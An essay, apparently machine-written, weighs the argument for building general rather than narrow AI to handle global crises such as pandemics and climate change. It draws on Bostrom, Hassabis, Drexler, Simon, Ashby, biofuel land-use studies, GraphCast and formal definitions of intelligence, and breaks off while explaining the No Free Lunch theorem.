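# The case for general rather than narrow AI in handling global crises

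## The argument and the terms it uses

The case for general AI in global crises holds that people should build an AI system that can reason about biology, economics, logistics and politics together. Its defenders, who include philosophers and the heads of some AI companies, point out that dangers such as pandemics and climate change involve many interacting factors. An AI system that does a single job, such as forecasting rain, covers only one piece of such a danger. Defenders also argue that the dangers people already live with are worse than the danger of building a general system.

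Critics answer that specialised systems under a competent coordinator could do the same work, or that governments fail in a crisis for reasons that better analysis would not fix. Many also think a very powerful general system would be more dangerous than any threat it might remove.

### Terms

A narrow AI system is built or trained for one kind of task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, only played chess. AlphaFold, from the laboratory Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. It learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment, and DeepMind then used it to predict some 200 million. AlphaFold is still narrow despite this quantity of data, because narrowness depends on the range of tasks a system is made for.

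*AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026) lists three features DeepMind looks for in a scientific problem before applying present techniques to it: an enormous number of possible combinations to search, enough data (or a simulator that can produce some), and a clear quantity to maximise or minimise. A defender of general AI can point out that an epidemic offers no such quantity, because lives, schooling, income and liberty all count and people weigh them differently.

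A general system performs, or can learn to perform, tasks across most domains of thought. Developers mostly speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they tend to mean a general system at about human level. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, told an interviewer for CMSWire that "general" means general learning, the ability to pick up new knowledge in any domain.

The leading models of 2026 can already write code, summarise meetings and prove mathematical conjectures. Whether they count as general depends partly on the definition. Jerome Glenn's *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority* (2025) classes generative AI as narrow and puts AI agents in a grey area between narrow and general. By the definition above, a model that can do all those things is general to a considerable degree, though how far its generality extends is still an open question.

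*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, defines a superintelligence as a general system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every domain, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community. They achieve things that no individual could, but he considers them too loosely integrated to count as intellects. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. A set of specialised programs with a committee to combine their answers would presumably be excluded for the same reason.

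A global crisis is a danger to people worldwide, and the most severe could cause human extinction. The usual examples are pandemics, nuclear war and severe climate change. The factors in a crisis interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another. For example, closing schools in an epidemic may save many lives or few depending on who looks after the children, and may save none if their grandparents do.

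### Who has made the argument

An early version of the argument appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by the British mathematician Irving John Good, which begins with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defined this as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man" (quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). Writers usually cite Good for the idea that such a machine would design still better machines, and a Gizmodo article observes that they almost always leave out his opening sentence. Good also believed that designers would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and he guessed that they would make the machine in man's own image.

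Bostrom's 2003 paper contains most of the argument. He finds it hard to think of any problem that a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve, and he names disease, poverty and environmental destruction. One reason is that such a system would do research better than any human, possibly better than all humans together, and would soon have tools that people lack. The second reason, which bears more directly on crises, is that he expects a superintelligence to be better than people at working out which policies would lead to which results and which means would best serve a given aim.

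Bostrom then considers the order in which technologies arrive. If advanced nanotechnology, which would let people build weapons and other things molecule by molecule, comes first, people have to survive its use in war or terrorism and then the arrival of superintelligence, which he thinks will probably come eventually if it is feasible. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it may protect them from the dangers of nanotechnology. To illustrate with invented figures, if the chance of disaster is 10 percent from nanotechnology and 20 percent from superintelligence, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent. If superintelligence comes first and then removes the other danger entirely, the chance of survival is 80 percent.

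That calculation holds the 20 percent fixed. If the extra years of preparation brought it below about 11 percent, waiting would be better. Bostrom's advice was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", but care and speed do not always go together. He returned to the question in 2026 with a formal model. In the 2003 paper, everything also depends on the machine's goals, since a well-meaning team that got them wrong might produce a superintelligence that tries to fill the earth with paperclip factories. Bostrom disagrees with Good on one point, warning against expecting an artificial mind to resemble a human one.

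Hassabis and his colleagues made this argument in 2010, when they pitched DeepMind to investors as a two-step business plan. He still describes it the same way, telling the Wall Street Journal for an October 2026 profile, "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, solve everything else." Mint reprinted the profile as *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. In an early 2016 interview that the Deccan Herald carried, he called the company's work "potentially a meta-solution to any problem". He gives his reasons most clearly in a 2017 Financial Times article, *The mind in the machine*, where he says climate change, macroeconomics and Alzheimer's disease are so intricate that even the best living experts have trouble mastering them well enough to make a breakthrough.

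Hassabis first used "everything else" to mean the big questions in science and medicine, but he told an audience at Stanford that the phrase now covers much more (McDowell, 2026). He is sure that AI will help with climate, energy and disease, and says he would worry far more about them if nothing like it were on the way. But he also said that, if he had had his way, he would have built AGI more slowly, in a research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory. It might have arrived ten years later, and in the meantime researchers would have split off specialised systems, "more AlphaFolds", to cure diseases. So the best-known advocate of the two-step plan thinks narrow systems could have delivered a good part of its benefits before AGI arrived.

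Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the leadership of Google DeepMind from Hassabis in August 2026 (Pichai and Hassabis, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*), has applied the argument to climate change. In *Real-world challenges for AGI* (2021), a summary of a talk he gave at a CERN forum, he predicts that advances in AGI research will "supercharge society's ability to tackle and manage climate change", citing the problem's urgency and its "complex and multifaceted nature". He also believes fusion power requires "a general algorithm that can solve many different components at once".

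Kavukcuoglu's two worked examples are narrow systems built with general methods. DeepMind developed the first with the Met Office, Britain's weather service. It takes 20 minutes of weather data and predicts heavy rain over the next 90 minutes, using the kind of model that generates images and video clips. DeepMind built the second with the Swiss Plasma Center and the technical university in Lausanne. It controls the shape of the hot plasma in a fusion experiment, at 10,000 interactions per second, using learning algorithms that researchers first developed for robotics. Kavukcuoglu treats each system as a step towards AGI and expects algorithms to become more general until they contribute to a system that "will help solve everything else, too". He also says that AI researchers cannot make significant progress on real-world problems without experts in the field.

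More recent statements tend to pair the promise with a warning. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, says on a World Economic Forum podcast that AI will help to cure cancer and may help to eradicate tropical diseases, then speaks of "immense and grave risks". Hassabis wrote in July 2026 that AI could bring "a new age for humanity", but only if people deploy it responsibly. According to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), he proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown if tests of a new model found major risks. Glenn thinks that AGI could help to reverse global warming "if managed well", and he lists the loss of such benefits among the likely consequences of leaving it unregulated.

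Most proponents claim only that general AI would help in handling global crises. This is a weaker claim than saying that it is necessary, or that the help is worth the risk.

### The five premises

None of the statements above contains the whole argument. Put together, and with the gaps filled in, it runs as follows.

1. Global crises consist of interacting factors, and people handle them badly when they go at them piece by piece.
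2. Generality is the property that lets a system handle a crisis whole, and human thinking is the model of it.
3. A general system can take account of all the relevant factors and outcomes.
4. Better analysis of a crisis would lead to better handling of it.
5. Building such a system removes more danger than it adds, and no safer route does as well.

The conclusion is that humanity should build general AI to handle its global crises.

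Without premise 1, nothing new is needed. If experts can divide a crisis into parts, solve each one and recombine the answers with little loss, then narrow systems and a coordinator are enough. The coordinator is whatever person, institution or program combines the systems' answers.

Premise 2 is needed to connect the difficulty to the remedy, because a crisis that can't be divided into parts might still be handled without general AI, for example by one enormous narrow model of the climate and the economy. The part about human thinking provides evidence that general intelligence is possible and gives builders a target. Hassabis uses it this way when he calls the human brain the only existence proof known so far. Anyone who leaves that part out, as Bostrom does, needs another account of what to build.

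Premise 3 is about performance. A general system may still miss the factor that decides the outcome, and then its breadth gives it no advantage over a panel of specialists.

The argument moves from knowledge to action in premise 4, where the difference between a scientific problem and a crisis starts to matter. Predicting the shapes of proteins solves the protein-folding problem, but even with a correct forecast of an epidemic, someone still has to make the vaccine, pay for it, and persuade people to take it.

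The argument needs premise 5 because someone could accept all of this and still refuse to build the system. Premise 5 compares two kinds of danger. Background risk is the yearly chance of catastrophe from causes other than AI, and it accumulates for as long as nothing changes. Transition risk is the one-off chance of catastrophe from building and launching a very powerful AI system. Even if it is worth accepting transition risk to reduce background risk, premise 5 also requires that no safer option would work as well. Possible alternatives include narrow systems under human coordinators, better institutions, and general systems that developers hold at roughly their present power.

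The argument needs all five of its premises to be true, which can be much less likely than any one of them being true. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent. This figure is only a rough guide, because the premises are not really independent and most of them can be true to a degree. If one premise failed, the argument would not establish that humanity should build general AI, but general AI could still be useful in a crisis.

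### A strong and a weak version

The word "all" in premise 3 largely determines how much the argument has to prove. In the strong version, a general system takes account of every relevant factor and every outcome. Hassabis's phrase "meta-solution to any problem" leans toward this version, as does Kavukcuoglu's statement that the path to AGI means accounting for "all the variations that our natural and social environments throw at us".

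The weak version is only that a general system would take account of more of the relevant factors than any alternative, whether that is a government department, a panel of scientists, or a set of specialised programs with someone to combine their answers. Bostrom's phrase about solving a problem "or at least" helping to solve it is compatible with this reading. Hassabis seems to hold a similar view when he speaks carefully. He tells Manyika that any finite system must specialise to some degree because time, memory and information are limited.

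The weak version is easier to believe, but it makes premise 5 harder to defend. If a general system could foresee everything that mattered, it might nearly eliminate background risk, and a fairly large transition risk could be worth taking. If it would do only somewhat better than the best alternative, that improvement is the whole benefit, and it has to outweigh the risk of building the system.

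## Whether a crisis can be divided among specialised systems

According to premise 1, people handle global crises badly when they deal with each factor separately, because the factors interact. A hypothetical epidemic shows how dividing the work can fail for this reason. Suppose a government can close schools, hand out food aid, do both or do neither. The figures below combine deaths, illness and hardship into a single measure of loss, so lower is better.

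| | No food aid | Food aid |
|---|---|---|
| Schools open | 100 | 105 |
| Schools closed | 110 | 60 |

Closing schools alone makes things worse, because poor families lose their school meals and parents go out to look for work and food, often with their children. Food aid alone also makes things slightly worse, because people queue for it while the infection keeps spreading in schools. With both measures, families have food and can stay at home, and losses fall to 60.

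School closure alone adds 10 to the losses and food aid alone adds 5, so summing the separate effects gives a predicted loss of 115 for the two together. The interaction is the actual figure minus that prediction, or 60 − 115 = −55.

If a separate specialised system controls each measure and can vary only that one, the school system compares losses of 100 with 110 and leaves the schools open. The food system compares 100 with 105 and hands out nothing. Both forecasts are accurate, but losses stay at 100, while a joint search over the four combinations finds 60. The result also depends on the starting point, because if both measures were already in place, neither system would withdraw its own. Losses would rise to 105 without the school closures, or to 110 without the food.

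Interaction doesn't always do this kind of damage. Suppose that closure alone reduced losses from 100 to 90, food aid alone to 95, and both together to 60. Adding the separate effects would give 85, so the interaction is −25. But each system would adopt its measure anyway, and losses would fall to 60 even if the two systems never communicated. Division fails when the interaction is large enough to reverse the choice a specialist would make alone. Showing that everything in a crisis is connected to everything else is therefore not enough to establish premise 1.

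Navigation apps may be an everyday example of the harmful kind. Gwern points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that an app which finds the best route for each driver separately can make traffic worse for all of them, because the drivers get in one another's way. Critics often accuse the apps of this, especially in Los Angeles.

### Ethanol and the missing land

The stakes were higher in biofuel policy, where specialists left out a factor that could reverse their answer. Since 2005 American law has required fuel companies to supply rising amounts of renewable fuel, most of which has been corn ethanol. The climate argument for ethanol is that corn absorbs carbon dioxide as it grows, which offsets part of what the engine emits. Analysts checked this with life-cycle models, which add up emissions from the farm to the exhaust pipe. In GREET, a widely used model, each megajoule of energy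 from corn ethanol causes 24 grams of emissions from growing the corn, 40 from refining it and 71 from burning the fuel, minus the 62 grams the corn absorbed. The total is 74 grams, with the difference due to rounding. The total for petrol is 92 grams, so ethanol appears to save 20 percent.

*Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases* (Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues, 2008) added the effects of changes in land use. When corn is made into fuel instead of food or animal feed, grain prices rise, and farmers around the world clear forest and grassland to grow more. The paper used a worldwide model of agriculture to estimate the effect of an extra 56 billion litres of American ethanol. Producing that much would take the corn from 12.8 million hectares of American cropland, and farmers would bring 10.8 million hectares of new land into cultivation, including 2.8 million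 in Brazil.

A hectare of corn grown for ethanol saves about 1.8 tonnes of emissions a year, whereas clearing a hectare of forest releases at least 604 tonnes, most of it quickly. Spread over 30 years, emissions from the clearing added 104 grams per megajoule and turned the 20 percent saving into a 93 percent increase. Ethanol would take 167 years to offset the carbon released. Even under much more favourable assumptions about crop yields, cleared land and ethanol technology, it would take 34 years.

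The effect of ethanol on the climate therefore depends on how farmers elsewhere respond to the price of corn, and a fuel model that holds land use fixed misses this interaction. This supports premise 1, but only up to a point. According to Searchinger and colleagues, many earlier analysts had acknowledged the land problem but left it out because it was difficult to quantify. A human team corrected the omission by joining two narrow models, one of fuel and one of farming, because its members knew where they connected.

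Later estimates are mostly lower. *Indirect Land-Use Change*, a review by the American environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, reports that the land-use figure for corn ethanol in GTAP, a model of the world economy, fell from 27 grams per megajoule in 2010 to 12 in 2017. One reason is that the modellers added former cropland now under pasture, which is cheaper for farmers to convert to crops than forest. Another is that they allowed for farmers harvesting the same field more often. Earlier versions of GTAP treated every increase in harvested area as an increase in cropland, but *The impact of considering land intensification and updated data* (Taheripour, Zhao and Tyner, 2017) cites United Nations data that contradict this for several important regions.

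By the 2008 figures, ethanol loses its advantage over petrol once land use adds more than about 18 grams, the difference between 92 and 74. Adding 27 grams would make ethanol worse than petrol, and adding 12 would leave it better, though figures from different models can be combined only roughly.

Not everyone has accepted the lower numbers. In *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022) estimated the law's effects on farmland between 2008 and 2016, counting only the United States. They put the resulting emissions at 38.7 grams per megajoule, including those from extra fertiliser, whereas the government's analysis had projected −3.8 for domestic land use. Ethanol comes out 24 percent worse than petrol if their figure replaces the government's, but 3 percent better if their figure is used in a recent version of GREET. They recommend a full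 reanalysis instead of such substitutions.

So after 18 years, specialists agree that the interaction exists but not on whether it is large enough to reverse the verdict. In its review, Resources for the Future traces much of the dispute to assumptions about future behaviour that historical data cannot settle, such as how far yields rise when prices do. A general system would face the same lack of data. Resources for the Future also warns that more complex models are not always better, since they can be harder to fit to evidence, and cites critics who say that most of GTAP's thousands of parameters have no empirical support. Anyone who hopes to avoid dividing a crisis by building one very large model of it would face these problems too.

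European lawmakers judged the land-use estimates too uncertain to include in each fuel's score, so they capped fuels made from food crops and ordered a phase-out of those with the highest land-use risk, including fuels made from palm oil. A coordinator who knows that an interaction exists can sometimes make rules to limit its effects without measuring it.

### Simon and Ashby

The American social scientist Herbert Simon gave the standard account of when a division of labour works in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the links inside its parts are much stronger than the links between them. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room reaches an even temperature within hours, but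 the building takes days. Someone predicting a cubicle's temperature over the next hour can ignore the other rooms. Over a week, the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures.

Simon and the economist Albert Ando put this into mathematics. They wrote the table of influences among a system's variables as P = P* + εC, where P* contains the influences within each part, C contains the influences between parts, and ε scales the influences in C. If ε is zero, the parts are separate problems, and if it is small, specialists can work alone in the short run and exchange a few summary figures in the long run. The invented epidemic does not meet this condition, because the link between the two measures is worth 55, while the measures themselves are worth only 10 and 5.

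Simon thought that complex systems tend to be nearly decomposable, with only weak links between their parts, because systems that grow out of stable smaller assemblies survive interruption better. This suggests that dividing a problem will often work, but not necessarily in a crisis, when weak links may become strong. For example, a hospital and a school can normally run independently for months, but in an epidemic, closing the school can keep nurses with children at home the next morning.

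Simon's theory doesn't establish that a general system would do better when division fails, either. He suspected that complex systems without this layered structure, if important ones exist, may largely escape human observation and understanding, and if he was right, they might escape a machine's understanding too.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described a limit on any regulator, meaning anything that acts to keep a system in an acceptable state. He called it the law of requisite variety. Suppose 100 different disturbances can occur and the regulator has five possible responses. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response, each response can bring at most one disturbance to any given outcome. Five responses can therefore bring at most five disturbances to the same outcome, so at least 100 ÷ 5 = 20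 different outcomes remain. The regulator would need 100 responses to reduce these to a single outcome.

A complicated crisis does not have to be managed by an equally complicated mind, because the law of requisite variety concerns how many responses a regulator has, not how it is built. A superintelligence that controls only one two-position switch has two possible responses, while ten specialised systems with two settings each have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, joint responses, which is more than enough for 100 disturbances.

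The law does create a difficulty for coordinators. If a committee sits above those ten systems and can only choose among four prepared plans, the 1,024 responses shrink to four and at least 25 outcomes remain. The law also gives only the minimum number of outcomes. A regulator with enough responses still has to pick the right one, which requires information about the disturbance and how the responses combine.

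### Many specialists and a coordinator

The main alternative to general AI is a collection of specialised systems, with a coordinator to handle the interactions that its proponents accept are part of a crisis. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed an influential version called Comprehensive AI Services in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Each service performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources. Developers keep adding services, including one that develops new services. Drexler argued that a comprehensive enough collection could provide what people want from a superintelligence without any single agent that pursues its own goals across every domain. He didn't dismiss the worry about such agents, and in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become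 agents*, he described its importance as "assumed, not debated".

A stricter version of the case for specialised systems would leave general AI unbuilt until someone proves it safe. Its supporters expect specialised systems, working with one another and with people, to deliver cures for most diseases and much of the technology for limiting climate change. They admit that a self-improving general system could do things no network of narrow systems could match, and that developing narrow systems one at a time may cost more. They think having systems that people can control justifies both drawbacks.

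The physicist Anthony Aguirre takes a position between these in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*. He would stop developers from building systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable all at once. He calls what remains "Tool AI", which includes human-level general systems as well as narrow ones. Developers could combine AI components and ordinary software into a composite system whose workings people can monitor. No component would come close to AGI, but the composite would be both highly general and highly capable. People would still make the important decisions, and the builders of any system that acted alone would have to state its probability of failure and justify the figure.

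Aguirre thinks humanity "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping at narrow AI. He says better nuclear physics doesn't require an artificial nuclear physicist, because human physicists would make good use of better tools. He concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer.

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Princeton, gives the most detailed design. It proposes "societies" of small language models, each specialised in one domain. A coordinating program, the orchestrator, breaks a question into parts and sends each part to a specialist model. For a patient with diabetic kidney disease, it might use models for diabetes, kidneys, the heart, drugs and clinical guidelines. The drug model has to run after the diagnosis and the state of the kidneys are known, because it needs both to check whether a prescription is safe.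 The models can also query one another, and a final stage checks their answers for conflicts and passes doubtful cases to a person.

Belova and colleagues have good evidence for specialised systems. One medical model was trained on 24,000 reasoning tasks, which its developers generated from a structured map of medical facts. It did significantly better than larger general models on a test of 3,675 questions in 15 areas of medicine. An even smaller medical model beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions. But these tests measure depth within medicine, and the proposal is weakest where work from different domains has to be combined.

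The method also depends on each domain having a reliable map of its facts and rules. Medicine has one, but it is hard to imagine the equivalent for public trust in a government, which affects almost every measure in an epidemic.

### What the coordinator has to know

In the invented epidemic, a competent coordinator solves the problem easily. It asks the food system how many families would stay at home if the schools closed and food was delivered, then enters that number into a model of the infection, which returns losses of 60. The coordinator has to know that the two measures should be considered together, but it doesn't have to master nutrition or epidemiology, which is a real point in favour of specialised systems.

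The coordinator's task grows quickly as measures are added. With 20 possible measures there are 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs, and any pair could interact the way schools and food do. An expert who checked one pair an hour would need nearly five working weeks to check them all, and there are another 1,140 groups of three. The number of complete plans is far larger. If Simon was right about most systems, few of the 190 pairs will matter much, but somebody has to work out which ones.

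Experiments on AI agents suggest that dividing work among them helps on some tasks and hurts on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 set-ups, using models from three developers on six kinds of task, with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides naturally into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than the single agent.

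Their explanation is that a single agent keeps everything it has learned in one memory, while a team has to compress its knowledge into messages and loses some of it. Coordination did limit errors, which multiplied about 17-fold when the agents worked independently and about 4-fold when a central agent checked their work.

These results show that some problems divide well and others badly. They are limited evidence about narrow AI, because every agent in the experiment was a general language model, whether it worked alone or split the work with others. The formula that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results explains only a little over a third of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87 percent of the cases they had held back.

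More capable models seem to gain less from dividing the work. Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could do more than 45 percent of a task. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in office software, where a separate planning agent modestly helped weaker models, mainly by making up for their limits. If this pattern holds for crises, the argument for division will weaken as general models improve.

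But agents may also differ in ways that no improvement in the model removes. A survey of the field, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), considers division most defensible when the agents have different permissions, sensors or owners, or expertise that others can verify independently. Such differences are common in a global crisis. A health ministry can't simply hand over its patients' records, and no army will share its satellite pictures with everyone involved. Even a very capable general system would have to work through separate institutions, with much the same loss of information between them.

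### Replies from the defenders of general AI

Even if a coordinator needs to know only how measures interact, defenders of general AI can ask how it would learn this. A purely statistical program can discover by experiment that two measures interact, if it has enough data on what happens when people use them separately and together. But with 20 measures, it needs at least 211 observations to estimate a starting level, 20 separate effects and 190 pairwise interactions, and an epidemic may offer only a handful before the important decisions have been made.

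The other way is to reason from knowledge of the world. For example, someone who puts together the facts that poor children eat at school and that hungry people go out can suspect a link between schools and food without running an experiment. This reasoning draws on many domains at once, which is roughly what generality means, so I find this the most persuasive reply.

The generality need not belong to a machine. The people who connected ethanol with Brazilian forest were general thinkers using specialised models. An AI system at about human level might think of more such links than a committee, because it has read more and works faster, but people can already do this kind of thinking.

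Another reply is that the rival proposal would itself produce general AI. Drexler's subtitle describes comprehensive services "as General Intelligence", Aguirre says his composite would be highly general, and Belova and colleagues expect their societies to come increasingly close to the breadth of AGI. Their orchestrator is itself a small general-purpose model. Even some who want to stop at narrow AI concede that a network of interacting narrow systems might come to act like a general one, with the dangers that would bring.

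If a general system is one that can perform tasks across most domains, then a large enough group of specialised systems with a good orchestrator qualifies. The disagreement is then largely about whether one model should hold all the knowledge, and whether people can inspect and interrupt the exchanges between the parts. Leading general models in 2026 already combine the two approaches, since they can call on specialised programs such as AlphaFold.

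Gwern argues that an arrangement with people in the middle won't last. He distinguishes tools, which give answers for people to act on, from agents, which act for themselves. Agents have an economic advantage because they don't have to wait for people. If human approval takes up half the time in a process, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed. He also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to gather, which experiments to run and how long to think about a question. And an agent can always do a tool's job by only giving answers.

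One of his examples is chess, where human players working with programs used to beat programs playing alone. From around 2007, the human partner's mistakes increasingly decided the games. But chess has fixed rules and an undisputed aim, so a human coordinator has less to contribute there than in a crisis where people disagree about what to protect.

This argument is stronger against human coordinators than against specialisation. An agent can be narrow, as a share-trading program is, and a program could coordinate specialised systems without a person. The point about speed also applies to general AI. If a cabinet takes nine days of a ten-day decision, replacing the specialised systems with one general system can save at most a day, unless the cabinet gives up its role in the decision.

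### Crises that resist division

Dividing a crisis among specialised systems is most likely to fail when its parts affect each other strongly, faster than the systems can exchange results, and in ways nobody has mapped beforehand. This is true of the first weeks of a pandemic with an unfamiliar germ and of a nuclear confrontation, which also allows no second attempt from which to learn. In a nuclear confrontation, the meaning of a troop movement depends on what a diplomat said that morning, and the other side responds to both. Separate systems for early warning, military readiness and diplomacy could each recommend a sensible precaution, but together the precautions could look like preparation for an attack.

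Crises in which each step limits the next are difficult for a related reason, if the planning results from Kim and colleagues carry over. When patients are moved out of a flooded city, for example, every bus sent to one hospital changes which roads and beds are available to the other buses.

The response to an asteroid on course for Earth would be far easier to divide. Astronomers can work out the orbit and pass a few numbers to the engineers who design a spacecraft to deflect it, while other people plan evacuations from the likely area of impact. Climate change is somewhere in between. Most of the links between its parts act over years, which gives specialists time to compare results and correct one another, but a correction can still come after a policy is set. The ethanol mandate was already law when Searchinger's team published its estimate.

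A crisis can also become easier to divide as it goes on. Once a government has learned that closing schools requires food aid, it can put both in one plan and leave the details to specialists.

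## What it means for a system to be general

Even if some crises resist division, it doesn't follow that a general system would handle them well. Premise 2 fills this gap with the claim that generality is the property that lets a system deal with a crisis as a whole. But "general" can mean at least three things. A system may perform many kinds of task, such as translating documents, planning deliveries and reading X-rays. It may take many factors into account in a single task. Or it may be able to learn tasks its builders never prepared it for.

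Responding to an epidemic requires breadth, because the work includes modeling the infection, moving supplies and writing announcements that people will believe. The model must also include enough factors to capture interactions, such as the one between school closures and food aid. If the pathogen is new, some of the work will be new too.

Arguments for general AI often show a need for only one of the three. Hassabis's point that climate change and macroeconomics are intricate is a good reason to want a system that takes in more factors than a person can, but not to want the same system to write contracts or learn a new game. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is mainly about breadth, while Hassabis's own definition of "general" is about learning.

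A fairly general learning method can still produce narrow systems. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game.

### Many factors, one task

Weather forecasting is the strongest counterexample to the view that a problem with many factors needs a general system. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system that covers the Earth with a grid of 1,038,240 points. Each point has 227 variables: five at the surface, such as temperature and air pressure, and six more, such as humidity, at each of 37 levels of the atmosphere. One snapshot therefore contains about 236 million numbers. GraphCast takes in two snapshots, six hours apart, and predicts the next one. It then feeds its prediction back in to predict the one after that, taking 40 steps to produce a ten-day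 forecast.

DeepMind trained GraphCast on 39 years of weather records and compared it with HRES, the best conventional forecast of its kind. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces HRES by solving the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer, which takes about an hour. GraphCast took less than a minute on a single chip and was more accurate on 90 percent of 1,380 targets, each a combination of variable, atmospheric level and lead time. The comparison left out rainfall because rainfall records have known biases.

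GraphCast's forecasts also become blurrier further ahead, and a blurred forecast can score well by avoiding large errors. Lam and colleagues checked for this by blurring each system's forecasts by the amount that gave it the best score, and GraphCast still scored better on 88 percent of the targets.

Later systems have improved on these results. The European Centre put its own learned model, AIFS, into daily operation in February 2025 and reported gains of up to 20 percent over physics-based forecasts on some measures. Google released WeatherNext 2 that November and said it beat the company's previous model on 99.9 percent of the combinations of weather variable and forecast lead time.

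A narrow system can process hundreds of millions of numbers, including the interactions among them, so intricacy alone is a poor argument for generality. GraphCast lacks variety in the factors it covers. DeepMind did not train it to track cyclones, but its forecasts help predict their paths because a separate program can find a storm in the forecast and follow it. The number of deaths, however, also depends on whether people believe the warning, whether they have cars, and whether the shelters accept their animals. None of these is among GraphCast's 227 variables, and a finer grid would not add them. Engineers could join GraphCast to a model of evacuation, as Searchinger's team joined a fuel model to a farming model, but somebody would first have to realise which factors are missing.

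### Two formal definitions

The best-known mathematical definition of machine intelligence is mostly about breadth. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter set it out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the system and μ is an environment, such as a game, a market or an epidemic, that supplies observations and rewards in response to what the system does. V(π, μ) is the total reward the system would collect there on average, which never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that could simulate the environment, so complicated environments have a high K. Σ means the sum over every environment that a computer could simulate, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the system's score.

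The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its program. A perfect result in a 3-bit environment adds 0.125 to the score, while one in a 30-bit environment adds about a billionth. Legg and Hutter based this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their idea of judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

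The weighting is a particular problem for crises because any realistic simulation of an epidemic would need an extremely long program, so handling the epidemic well would add almost nothing to Υ. A system could earn nearly all of its score on simple puzzles. Υ is also difficult to turn into a practical test because a computer can't calculate it exactly and can only approach its value in the limit, as Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

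*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks, after allowing for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Chollet objected to measuring skill alone because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a game about delivering supplies, one after ten rounds and the other after a million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

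Chollet's definition suits crises better, since a new pandemic gives few chances to practice. But it is always relative to a range of tasks, so a system that learns puzzles efficiently may not learn epidemiology efficiently.

In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) draws on both definitions and describes general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use competencies in any domain, "given sufficient time and information". Time and information are usually scarce in a crisis, so a system could meet Bakshi's definition and still learn too slowly to be useful.

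### The No Free Lunch theorem

Some researchers think AI developers should not aim for generality at all. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should pursue systems that learn important tasks quickly and then specialise in them. They prefer definitions based on learning because researchers can measure how quickly a system adapts, whereas a list of tasks for it to perform has no end. Yann LeCun, a member of the group, has argued publicly with Hassabis about whether even human intelligence is general.

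Goldfeder and colleagues favour specialists partly because of the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Goldfeder and colleagues take the theorem to show that no single general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem, and so that a system good at literally everything is not feasible.

The theorem itself is about search. Take a finite set of options and a finite set of possible scores, and let a function f assign a score to each option. An algorithm tries the options one at a time without repeating any, and it may use the scores so far to choose what to try next. Let d be the sequence of scores it has seen after m trials. For any two such algorithms, a₁ and a₂, and for any m and d,

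Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where P is the probability of seeing the sequence d, and each sum runs over every possible function f. If all functions are equally likely, the two algorithms have the same chance of seeing any given sequence of scores. Their average performance is therefore the same on any measure that depends only on those scores.

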